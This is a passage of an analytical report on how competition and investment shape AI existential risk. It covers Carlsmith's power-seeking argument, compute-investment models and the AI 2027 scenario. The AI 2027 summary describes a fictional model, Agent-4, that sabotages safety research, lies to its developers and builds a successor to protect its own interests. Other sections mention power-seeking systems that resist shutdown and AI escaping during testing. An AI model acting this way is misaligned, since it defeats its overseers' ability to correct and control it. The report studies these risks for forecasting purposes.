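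These results are compatible with the 2026 experiment because the followers faced a different choice. In a patent race, moving faster costs money, so a player who is far behind can save money by giving up. In the AI race game, Unsafe was faster and paid more in every round, so a player who gave up on winning still had no financial reason to switch to Safe.

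## Incentives as one probability in a chain: Carlsmith's argument on power-seeking AI

Race models show how competition could make developers careless once a race has begun. Estimating the whole risk from a technology also requires the probabilities that someone builds it, that it goes wrong, and that people fail to stop it. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) multiplies six such probabilities, including the probability that there will be strong incentives to build the technology.

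### Six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so an APS system with faulty objectives might try to gain it and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

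Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true, and the first five premises concern events before 2070. The last column shows what the overall probability would be if only that row's premise were certain.

| Premise | Probability | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
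| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.4% |

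The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so it doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about incentives.

Raising the incentive premise from 80% to 100% increases the total only from 5.1% to 6.4%, because the premise is already likely. Lowering it could change the total more, since 40% would halve the total and zero would reduce it to zero. Zero would be too low, though, because, as Carlsmith notes, people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity.

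### Where the 80% comes from

Carlsmith gives three grounds for the 80% and puts most weight on the first, usefulness. Running a company, designing an experiment and fighting a war all involve choosing actions by predicting their results, so systems that couldn't do this would leave much valuable work undone. Second, the most efficient way to automate many tasks might be to train one planner with broad knowledge of the world and adapt it to each task, even where a narrower tool would do. Third, developers might produce a planner unintentionally while training a system for something else, such as predicting text.

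Carlsmith counts all three as incentives. By his definition, if customers want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. But a developer that doesn't know its system can plan has not chosen to build a system that plans. A tax or liability rule that changed what developers earn might therefore do little to reduce this part of the 80%.

The other 20% is mainly the chance that valuable tasks turn out not to need these abilities. Carlsmith points out that people have often been wrong about which human abilities a machine will need for a task. Specialised systems might do most of the work. To replace a chief executive, for example, one system could propose plans, another could predict what the plans would earn and a third could check whether they were legal. But together those systems would still be making plans, so dividing the work reduces the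 danger mainly if people keep doing some of the steps. Carlsmith expects pressure to automate those steps too as the machines become faster.

In 2021 Carlsmith could still count existing AI as evidence for the 20% chance that incentives would not be strong, because it mostly lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. That evidence was much weaker by 2026, when the leading developers were selling agents that plan and carry out long software tasks. This largely settles whether customers will pay for planning, but not whether they will pay for the full combination in the premise. A company might want an agent that repairs its software but have no use for one that understands what it could do with control of the company's servers. Developers may find it hard to sell the first without the second, though, because training on text from the internet does little to limit what a system knows about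 its own situation.

A reader who thinks the agents justify 95% for the incentive premise would raise the total only to 6.1%. The agents may matter more as evidence for the first premise, that APS systems are feasible. Being certain of both premises and keeping Carlsmith's other figures would give a total of 9.9%.

### Incentives in the later premises

The 80% covers only the incentive to build. Incentives also affect whether developers deploy a flawed system and whether they correct it, and those decisions come under the third, fourth and fifth premises.

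Carlsmith lists several incentives for a developer to deploy a flawed system, including profit, power, prestige, the chance to cure diseases and the fear that a rival will deploy first. Lost customers, lawsuits, regulation and the danger to the decision-makers themselves could deter it. He cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But a company that bears only part of the harm, like the developer in the launch example, may accept a risk that is bad for society as a whole.

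When there are many developers, a few incautious ones are enough to cause trouble. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they would seize power if that got them more food or entertainment. Even if everyone knew this, someone would probably use them in a pandemic or a war, and anyone who refused would fall behind.

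Competition can also stop developers from acting on a warning. Weak systems may misbehave early enough for developers to catch and study the problem. But if the remedy makes a system slower or less capable, developers who adopt it lose ground to competitors who don't. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet climate change was still getting worse when he wrote.

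Carlsmith doesn't think a race to the bottom on AI safety is inevitable. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, but they haven't raced to the bottom on drug safety, possibly because of regulation, liability and market forces.

His own figures suggest how strongly he links incentives to the third premise. In a shorter version of the argument that omits the incentive premise, he lowers the third from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives a flawed system is less likely to be attractive enough to deploy. The 35% has to average over the 80% of cases with strong incentives and the 20% without, so the figure without them must be about 15%:

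0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%.

Strong incentives therefore make the third premise nearly three times as likely. These are rounded guesses, so the ratio is rough, but a test that changes only the 80% does not capture this effect.

Suppose that fierce competition raises the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth premises by ten percentage points each, and that cooperation lowers them by the same amount. The ten-point figure is invented for illustration. The table compares the resulting overall probabilities with those from changing a single premise.

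| Premises changed | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive premise only | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Third premise only | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Third, fourth and fifth together | 2.4% | 9.3% |

When competition affects all three later premises, the risk is nearly four times as high with fierce competition as with cooperation. Competition seems hardly to matter if an analyst considers it only under the incentive premise.

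### Objections to multiplying

The same example shows how ignoring dependence between premises can mislead. Suppose an analyst thinks fierce competition and cooperation are equally likely. The three premises then average 40%, 65% and 40%, as in Carlsmith's original list, and multiplying the full list gives 5.1%. But the average of the two totals, 2.4% and 9.3%, is 5.9%. If the third premise comes true, that is evidence of fierce competition, so the analyst should raise the fourth to 67.5%. If the fourth also comes true, the fifth rises to about 44%. Leaving both unchanged understates the total because it treats the premises as independent when competition affects all three.

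Carlsmith defines his probabilities as conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying them is correct if his estimates fully account for those premises being true. He concedes that this is difficult, because people struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true.

A long chain of premises can also lower the total probability merely because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to 35%. Carlsmith checked for this by reducing the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also restated it as a series of ways to avoid catastrophe and got about a 95% chance of avoiding it. He adds that using very few premises can hide other necessary steps. These checks are not independent of his first estimate, because he had grown used to the original six premises and tried to make his figures consistent.

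Carlsmith's premises leave out some routes to catastrophe. A system might escape during testing, for instance, without anyone deciding to deploy it. He therefore calls his total a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. He doesn't try to cover catastrophes in which people misuse AI that works as intended.

The result's precision is the easiest thing to criticise. When Carlsmith entered low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He defends using numbers because they reveal disagreements that a phrase like "significant risk" hides.

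Other people's estimates differ. Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, asked AI safety researchers to review the argument and give their own probabilities. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the reviewers' median estimate of the overall risk was 9.15%, and a curve fitted to their answers suggests that about one expert in ten would put it above 17%. A few reviewers did not accept the division into six premises.

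Most of these people already worked on AI safety. Carlsmith says that he and the people he talks to most about the subject are "heavily selected" for concern about it, and that this probably affects his judgement. The Atomic Energy Commission had an interest in low estimates of reactor risk, whereas a funder that works to reduce a risk may attract people who think the risk is high.

### Trees, maps and pathways

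A fault tree, which Rasmussen's team used for reactors, can include several routes to the same disaster. If a second, independent route had a 3% chance of causing catastrophe, including it would raise the total from Carlsmith's 5.1% to about 8%. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, 2017) combines a fault tree with an influence diagram, which uses arrows to show how decisions and conditions affect the events in the tree. The model includes the human side of AI research and management as well as properties of the AI. In such a diagram, competition can be a single condition with arrows to several events, as in the worked example. Barrett and Baum concentrated on AI that repeatedly improves itself, which Carlsmith's argument does not require.

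The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps a wider set of disputes and how they connect. The disputes include how developers might reach high-level machine intelligence, whether progress will be sudden, how much safety research helps and how people might lose control. The project's software lets users enter probabilities and explore the consequences.

Members of the project later built a numerical model of Carlsmith's argument, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. The model separates the deployment of a flawed system from the damage it does, which makes it clearer where the incentive to deploy enters the argument. But the first screen has a separate slider for each of Carlsmith's six probabilities, so a user who thinks competition affects several of them has to move each one.

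The project's members hope that explicit models will help opposing camps see where they disagree. They cite a dispute over how to decommission oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which a model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan. But those organisations were arguing about existing structures, whereas nobody can yet test most of the probabilities in Carlsmith's argument.

The failure-mode analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, gives no probabilities. It lists competitive deployment as a pathway alongside misaligned AI, human misuse and organisational failure, but also describes competition acting through other mechanisms, such as weaker evaluation. It rejects a single formula that multiplies the same factors for every pathway, since misuse, for example, can cause severe harm through a system with little autonomy. It also describes a gradual route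 in which people hand over so many decisions that they permanently lose control without any initial disaster, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise requires $1 trillion of damage.

Treating competition as a pressure on other mechanisms helps an analyst avoid counting the same disaster under both "competition" and "inadequate testing". But without probabilities, the analyst can't estimate how much easing competition would reduce the risk.

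### What experts' ratings can support

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did estimate the risk from competition alone. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study had 272 participants and three rounds in late 2025, and covered 24 risks over the following five years. Participants rated the severity of only those risks they claimed to know about, and 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics.

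These experts gave competition a mean severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, which put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of catastrophic harm at 16.6% if companies and governments continued as before, and at about 7% if they made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise and far short of the permanent loss of power in his fifth, so the 16.6% can't replace any figure in his argument.

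An analyst also cannot add the study's figure for competitive dynamics to its other figures, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, and the harm from those systems could also count under dangerous capabilities, which experts rated at 21.5%. The raters also had different harms in mind. One expected firms to release models that the firms privately believed would do great damage. Another counted suicides linked to chatbots, reasoning that competition encourages developers to keep users engaged.

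Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies. They warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The 95% interval around the 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) reflects variation among the raters but not errors they share.

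The ratings are better evidence of priorities. People who study competition consider it one of the most serious AI risks, and they think affordable measures would more than halve the chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues point out that part of that fall may reflect a high starting point. But the estimate for competition started lower than the one for dangerous capabilities and fell by about the same ten points.

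For an estimate like Carlsmith's, it would be more useful to ask experts for the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth premises twice, once assuming fierce competition and once assuming cooperation. Their answers could replace the invented ten points in the worked example.

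## Investment as a variable in forecasts of AI progress

Carlsmith's first premise is that building APS systems will become both possible and financially feasible. If funders are willing to spend more, developers can train such systems sooner, which leaves less time to make them safe.

Forecasters often express what training requires as effective computing power, the amount of computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles it. For a single training run,

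effective computing power = money spent × computation per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms.

### A path, a response and a plan

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, using six comparisons with the human brain known as "biological anchors". Cotra then projected when a developer could afford that much computation. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists three trends behind the projection: better algorithms, cheaper computation and a growing willingness to spend. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes the result as a probability for each year that the necessary computation is available.

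This approach sets willingness to spend in advance, so projected spending follows the same path however much AI earns. If that path is wrong, the forecast date will be wrong too, but progress in chips and algorithms limits the error. For example, if these together improve threefold each year, spending only a tenth of the assumed amount delays the result by about two years.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's model builds on Cotra's but lets investment respond to automation. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, the economic impact attracts more investment, and the investment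 pays for better AI. Automation also speeds up work on chips, which makes computation cheaper.

This matters for safety because the money arrives when little time remains. In an invented example, chips and algorithms together again improve threefold a year, while spending grows by 50% a year until AI can do a fifth of all tasks, then triples each year. A tenfold increase in effective computing power takes about 18 months before that point and about 13 months after it.

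*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, derives investment from the returns it will bring. The three approaches differ most clearly when AI is about to become very profitable. Cotra's spending path does not change, spending in Davidson's model rises as the profits appear, and spending in GATE has already risen in anticipation.

### The loop in GATE

The funder in GATE is an imaginary planner who runs the whole world economy. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, and AI to give a typical household the most valuable stream of consumption over time.

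AI investment pays for chips, data centres, and research on hardware and software. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new purchases. About 30% of the chip stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Building quickly also costs more because suppliers need time to expand. With invented settings for GATE's cost formula, doubling the stock in a year costs 2.3 times the normal price of the new chips, and tripling it costs 4.3 times the normal price. Tripling therefore adds twice as many chips as doubling, but costs 3.7 times as much in total.

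The planner then divides computing power between training new systems and running existing ones. Training increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and running more copies gets more of those tasks done. The two can partly replace each other. In GATE's example, letting a system use 100 times as much computation on a hard task improves its abilities as much as 10 times as much training would.

The share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of effective computing power. If full automation needs 10,000 times the computing power at which automation begins, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of the tasks not yet automated at the start. Copies of the AI join the workforce as "digital workers". The planner can buy more of these workers, unlike human ones, so output grows, but the tasks that only people can do limit this growth. The planner invests part of the extra output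 in more chips and research, which raises effective computing power again.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, reports that simulated spending on computing power may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time, well before AI produces much of value. In the model's simulations, the economy grows during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the planner's best AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. They reason that the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year and AI could capture much of that, so bringing full automation forward is worth a very large sum.

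Real investors spent far less than the 24% of world output that GATE's planner initially invests. Two optional additions to the model make the planner more like them. The first reduces the apparent return on research, since a company that makes a discovery can't keep all the benefit. The second makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. Potlogea and Ho cut the apparent return by a factor of ten and had the planner assign a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks. The planner can't tell whether automation will stop there until AI passes 30%, so early investment is risky. The first addition alone barely changed the initial investment, but both together reduced it to about 15% of world output.

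Potlogea and Ho treat the remaining gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they note that the harms of AI development count against this conclusion. They also say they can't identify the main cause of the gap. Because the model overshoots this far in its first year, it is weak evidence that investors, and not the model, are wrong. Epoch AI calls some of the predictions unrealistic and recommends reading the results as a description of how the forces interact rather than as forecasts.

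The paper lists many limitations of GATE, including that it leaves out the supply of training data, progress in other technologies, and the robots that AI would need for physical work. For a risk model, the most serious omission is competition. GATE has one planner and no rival companies, so it can't show a developer releasing a system early to beat a competitor. It also leaves out the possibility of catastrophe, so faster automation carries no penalty for lost safety work.

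### How long a hundredfold increase takes

The effect of money on dates depends on how fast everything else improves. According to Epoch AI (2026), chips deliver 1.49 times as much computation per dollar each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 8.9 a year on a flat budget, and by about 17.9 if the budget doubles every year. The time to a hundredfold increase is

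log 100 ÷ log(annual growth factor),

which gives 1.6 years with doubling and 2.1 years without. A complete stall in spending costs six months.

| Annual gain from software | Spending doubles yearly | Spending stays flat | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold in both cases | 1.6 years | 2.1 years | 6 months |
| Twofold in both cases | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | 20 months |
| Sixfold, but 3.7-fold if spending stalls | 1.6 years | 2.7 years | 13 months |

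The second row is closer to the older studies that GATE cites, which cover a period when the required computation halved every 9 to 16 months and money mattered much more.

The third row drops the assumption that software improves at the same rate regardless of spending. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

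(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If a stall halves the computing power researchers would otherwise have had, progress slows by about 27%, and a sixfold annual gain becomes a 3.7-fold one. The exponents are one analyst's modelling choice, so the 13-month figure is only a rough guide.

Delaying a technology reduces its risk only if people use the extra time to make it safer. Suppose the technology would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrived today, and each year of safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk. If a stall in investment delays its arrival from 1.6 years from now to 2.1, the chance falls from 7.0% to 6.3%. But safety research needs funding too. If the stall slowed that research so that each year removed only a tenth of the remaining risk, the chance after 2.1 years would be 8.0%, higher than the 7.0% without the stall.

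### The money in 2026

Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* puts the capital spending of the five largest cloud-computing companies at about $380 billion in 2025. It describes a paper that estimates $755 billion for 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure, and $1.09 trillion for 2027. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

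On 5 November, two days after American midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centres, the S&P 500 share index fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) describes investors worrying about financing, construction delays and the returns on AI spending. During the day, the chipmaker Nvidia fell 9% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12%. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. On 16 November the Nasdaq index was still more than 10% below its October peak, though EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Drop Exposes Questions Over AI Spending and Power Demand* (2026) cautions that prices alone don't show that investors' thinking has changed.

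A fall in share prices doesn't immediately reduce spending. Companies with signed leases have to keep paying, and those with large profits can build without selling shares. Companies that borrow to build, such as CoreWeave, would probably cut back first. Even then, computing power would be affected only later, because the largest data centres take about two years to build. UBS analysts cited by Reuters thought that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the American capacity expected to open in 2028.

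The leading AI developers also have some protection in a slump. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and August. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-funded developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If other users gave up computing power in a slump, the leading developers could rent it, as long as their customers kept paying.

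However, they have become used to very fast growth. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If its training budgets grow as fast as its total compute spending, a sudden stall would delay a hundredfold increase by about ten months, rather than the six months in the table's first row.

The strongest reason to expect a short delay comes from inside the industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource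 for AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made similar points the same day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that progress may speed up even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

OpenAI's data also point to acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. That is a far bigger change than one would expect from a doubling of spending, although the error alone doesn't show how much of the change came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs.

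Some apparent algorithmic progress may depend on spending, because certain algorithms help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company triples its training computation in a year and its software seems to become about three times as efficient. At the previous year's scale, the same software would be only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson thinks the effect is small in practice and asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

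On these figures, a complete stall in spending from late 2026 would delay the next hundredfold increase by about 6 to 13 months. The older estimates of software progress imply a delay of roughly 14 to 26 months. Capabilities that depend on the data centres due in 2028 could be delayed further.

### What spending reveals about returns

Unlike GATE's planner, who knows what investment will bring, real investors have to guess, and some economists infer those guesses from investors' spending. The paper in Windfall Trust's brief uses this method to estimate that output by 2030 could be 5 to 58 percentage points higher, depending on assumptions about market power, the chance of a boom and the cost of expanding quickly. Jessica Wachter reasons similarly about productivity in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of conference call on AI investment, productivity growth*, while accepting that people could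 make mistakes.

Investors may also follow one another. Potlogea and Ho list conformism as one possible reason why real spending is so far below GATE's, but it could equally push spending too high. If five companies each build because the other four are building, their $755 billion does not reflect five independent judgments. Some of them also sell computing services to the developers they invest in, so part of the money returns to them as revenue and makes demand look stronger. A model in which investment depends on expected returns would then need a second variable for what other investors are doing, and it would produce sudden reversals as well as booms.

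Rivalry gives companies another reason to spend too much. GATE's research discount covers benefits that a company can't keep, which lead it to invest too little, but not business that it takes from a competitor. That business is worth a great deal to the company and nothing to the economy as a whole. In the launch example, it accounted for $20 billion of the developer's incentive to hurry.

Funders also invest in what will sell, and that may not advance AI capabilities. For example, a data centre that runs existing systems for customers adds to capital spending but may not make the most capable system any better. A forecaster who estimates arrival dates from total spending will therefore expect dangerous capabilities too soon if most of the money goes to running existing systems. The forecast will be too late if revenue from those systems funds research that doesn't appear in any public budget.

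### When a government pays

A government that wants a military or national advantage can fund a capability that nobody would buy, such as finding weaknesses in an enemy's networks. It can keep funding it when the stock market falls, and might even spend more then to stop its country's developers from falling behind. In Davidson's loop, investment grows with AI's economic impact, but this government's investment would grow in response to what a rival government is doing. GATE doesn't model this response because its planner has no rival.

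In a simple model with invented numbers, two governments each spend $20 billion a year on AI for their own purposes, plus 80 cents for every dollar the other spends. They settle at $100 billion each, since 20 + 0.8 × 100 = 100. If one of them then finds a new military use worth another $10 billion a year, they settle at about $128 billion and $122 billion. The extra $10 billion raises their combined spending by $50 billion a year, and transformative AI arrives sooner for reasons that a forecast of AI's profits would not include.

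Secrecy makes such spending harder to forecast. Companies publish their capital spending, but a government can hide a military programme and may misjudge its rival's, as the US Air Force did with Soviet missiles in the 1950s. Governments still face outside pressure, since the voters who opposed data centres in November also elect the people who approve government budgets. A government can also pay for safety research that earns nothing, as the AEC did with Rasmussen's study.

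The same arithmetic applies to cuts. If one government cuts its spending from $20 billion to $10 billion and the other sees the cut, their combined spending falls by $50 billion. If the cut stays hidden, the other government keeps spending $100 billion, and the total falls by only $10 billion.

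## Scenarios and games: AI 2027 and Intelligence Rising

A scenario can show how officials would respond to a warning that their own system is dangerous, which a formula for how much two governments spend on AI can't. The scenario's writer gives named actors their resources, rivals and information, then reasons out what each would do next. The actors face the same kinds of pressure as the teams in a race model, but the writer's judgement replaces the equations.

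The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which drew almost a million visitors to its website within weeks of its release in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material as a story. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

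### A two-month lead

The leading developer in AI 2027 is a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In mid-2026 its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, to widen its lead over competitors. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, so its government pools the resources of its AI companies and sends spies to steal OpenBrain's models. In February 2027 they steal one called Agent-2. By August, DeepCent is two months behind.

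In September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. But Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where someone could check the answer.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. Agent-4 does better on some safety research when the researchers add random noise to its workings, which suggests it has been sabotaging the work. Tools that look for signs of deception inside the model also keep raising alarms, though they are known to raise false ones. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to an older model. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain, and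 the committee votes on whether to slow down.

### Two endings from one vote

Members who want to continue argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause could hand the lead to China. Let p be the chance that continuing ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that slowing down lets China win. Let e be how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with a catastrophe, like enmity in the 2013 race model. If slowing down removes the danger from Agent-4, a member who considers nothing else votes to continue when

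p < q × e.

With invented values of 50% for q and 0.6 for e, the member accepts up to a 30% chance of catastrophe. If a longer lead cut q to 10%, the limit would be 6%. A member who expected DeepCent to lose control of its own AI would put e close to 1, which would raise the limit to almost 50% if q were still 50%.

The value of a two-month lead depends on how fast research is moving. At Agent-4's speed, two months bring almost nine years' worth of ordinary progress in algorithms, so even a short pause seems to sacrifice a lot of progress. If AI only doubled the speed of research, two months would bring four months' worth.

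In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor that will protect Agent-4's interests. China, now three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' warnings, offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that America shouldn't stop when it is winning, and he agrees. Both countries hand more and more of their armies and factories to AI, which eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon.

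In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 the other way because of public pressure and its members' fear of misalignment. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. Its replacement reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. By December OpenBrain has lost its lead. It recovers only because the President has used emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of five other American companies and sell it most of their computing power.

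Competition also continues in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. When OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028, some of its researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close behind for OpenBrain to wait. Humans remain in control because the new safety methods work, but that control belongs to a small committee.

| Turn in the story | Main incentive | What the writers had to judge |
|---|---|---|
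| OpenBrain automates its own research | Staying ahead of China and American rivals | How much this speeds up progress |
| China steals Agent-2 | Too little computing power to catch up alone | Whether the theft succeeds, and when |
| OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 | Faster research and better cybersecurity | Whether it is misaligned, and whether anyone notices |
| The committee votes | Fear of losing to China, against public anger and fear of the AI | The result |
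| The President rejects a pause (race ending) | Keeping a lead that seems to be growing | Whether a frightened rival's offer would change his mind |
| Rivals give up their computing power (slowdown ending) | Concessions and a place in the merged project | Whether their leaders would accept |

The incentives in AI 2027 do little to determine the outcome of the vote, since everything before it is the same in both endings and the result reverses if two members change sides. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them, then added a more hopeful ending from roughly the same starting point. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they don't recommend the rest of the more hopeful ending.

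The earlier turns are uncertain too. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming, in which case there would be no vote. A detailed story is less likely than any of its steps. If each of the six turns in the table had a 70% chance, given the ones before, the chance of all six would be about 12%. The last two turns belong to different endings, so no single story contains all six, but either ending has many further steps. This doesn't make the general danger unlikely, because many other stories could lead to the same outcome.

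### Later revisions

In July 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI could do all of a leading company's coding. In November they explained in a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, then checked its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75%, though the project considers that a worse guide. The project estimates that if progress stayed at 65% of the predicted pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Slower growth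 in computing power and research staff could delay it further.

Later that year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% of the predicted pace. By the same arithmetic, superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the observation that several American companies were competing for the lead by early 2026. In this version, OpenBrain has two American rivals, each only a month behind. Adding these rivals matters more for incentives than changing the date. If a committee could stop only OpenBrain, another American company would take the lead within weeks, so a useful pause would have to cover all three.

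### Intelligence Rising

One way to check a scenario writer's judgement is to let other people make the decisions. In the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, teams play AI companies and governments. Over several rounds they choose research projects and policies and bargain with each other, while facilitators work out the consequences.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It reports that races between the teams were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Teams reached international agreements but often struggled to sustain them. Companies' interests clashed with those of governments, cybersecurity mattered repeatedly, and unexpected crises could change the direction of a game.

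These patterns resemble *AI 2027* in several ways, but they only weakly confirm it. The game's designers decide what teams can gain by racing and how dangerous racing is, so a race may reflect the rules as much as the players. The game also had no control group, such as teams playing without a rival. People who choose to spend hours playing an AI strategy game may worry more about AI than the executives and officials they portray. The facilitators were also reporting on their own game, so they may have more readily noticed and remembered sessions that fitted their expectations.

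A better test would randomly assign groups to two versions of the game, for instance with and without a way to verify that rivals are keeping an agreement. Observers who didn't know the purpose of the test could record how each game ended. Even so, 43 games would reveal only large effects. If about half ended in catastrophe, the catastrophe rates of the two versions would have to differ by roughly 30 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

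The exercise is more useful for finding possibilities that a modeller has missed. A player may propose a merger, leak a secret or break a treaty in a way that the model left out. One game can show that such a move is possible, but not how likely it is.

### A limit on monthly risk

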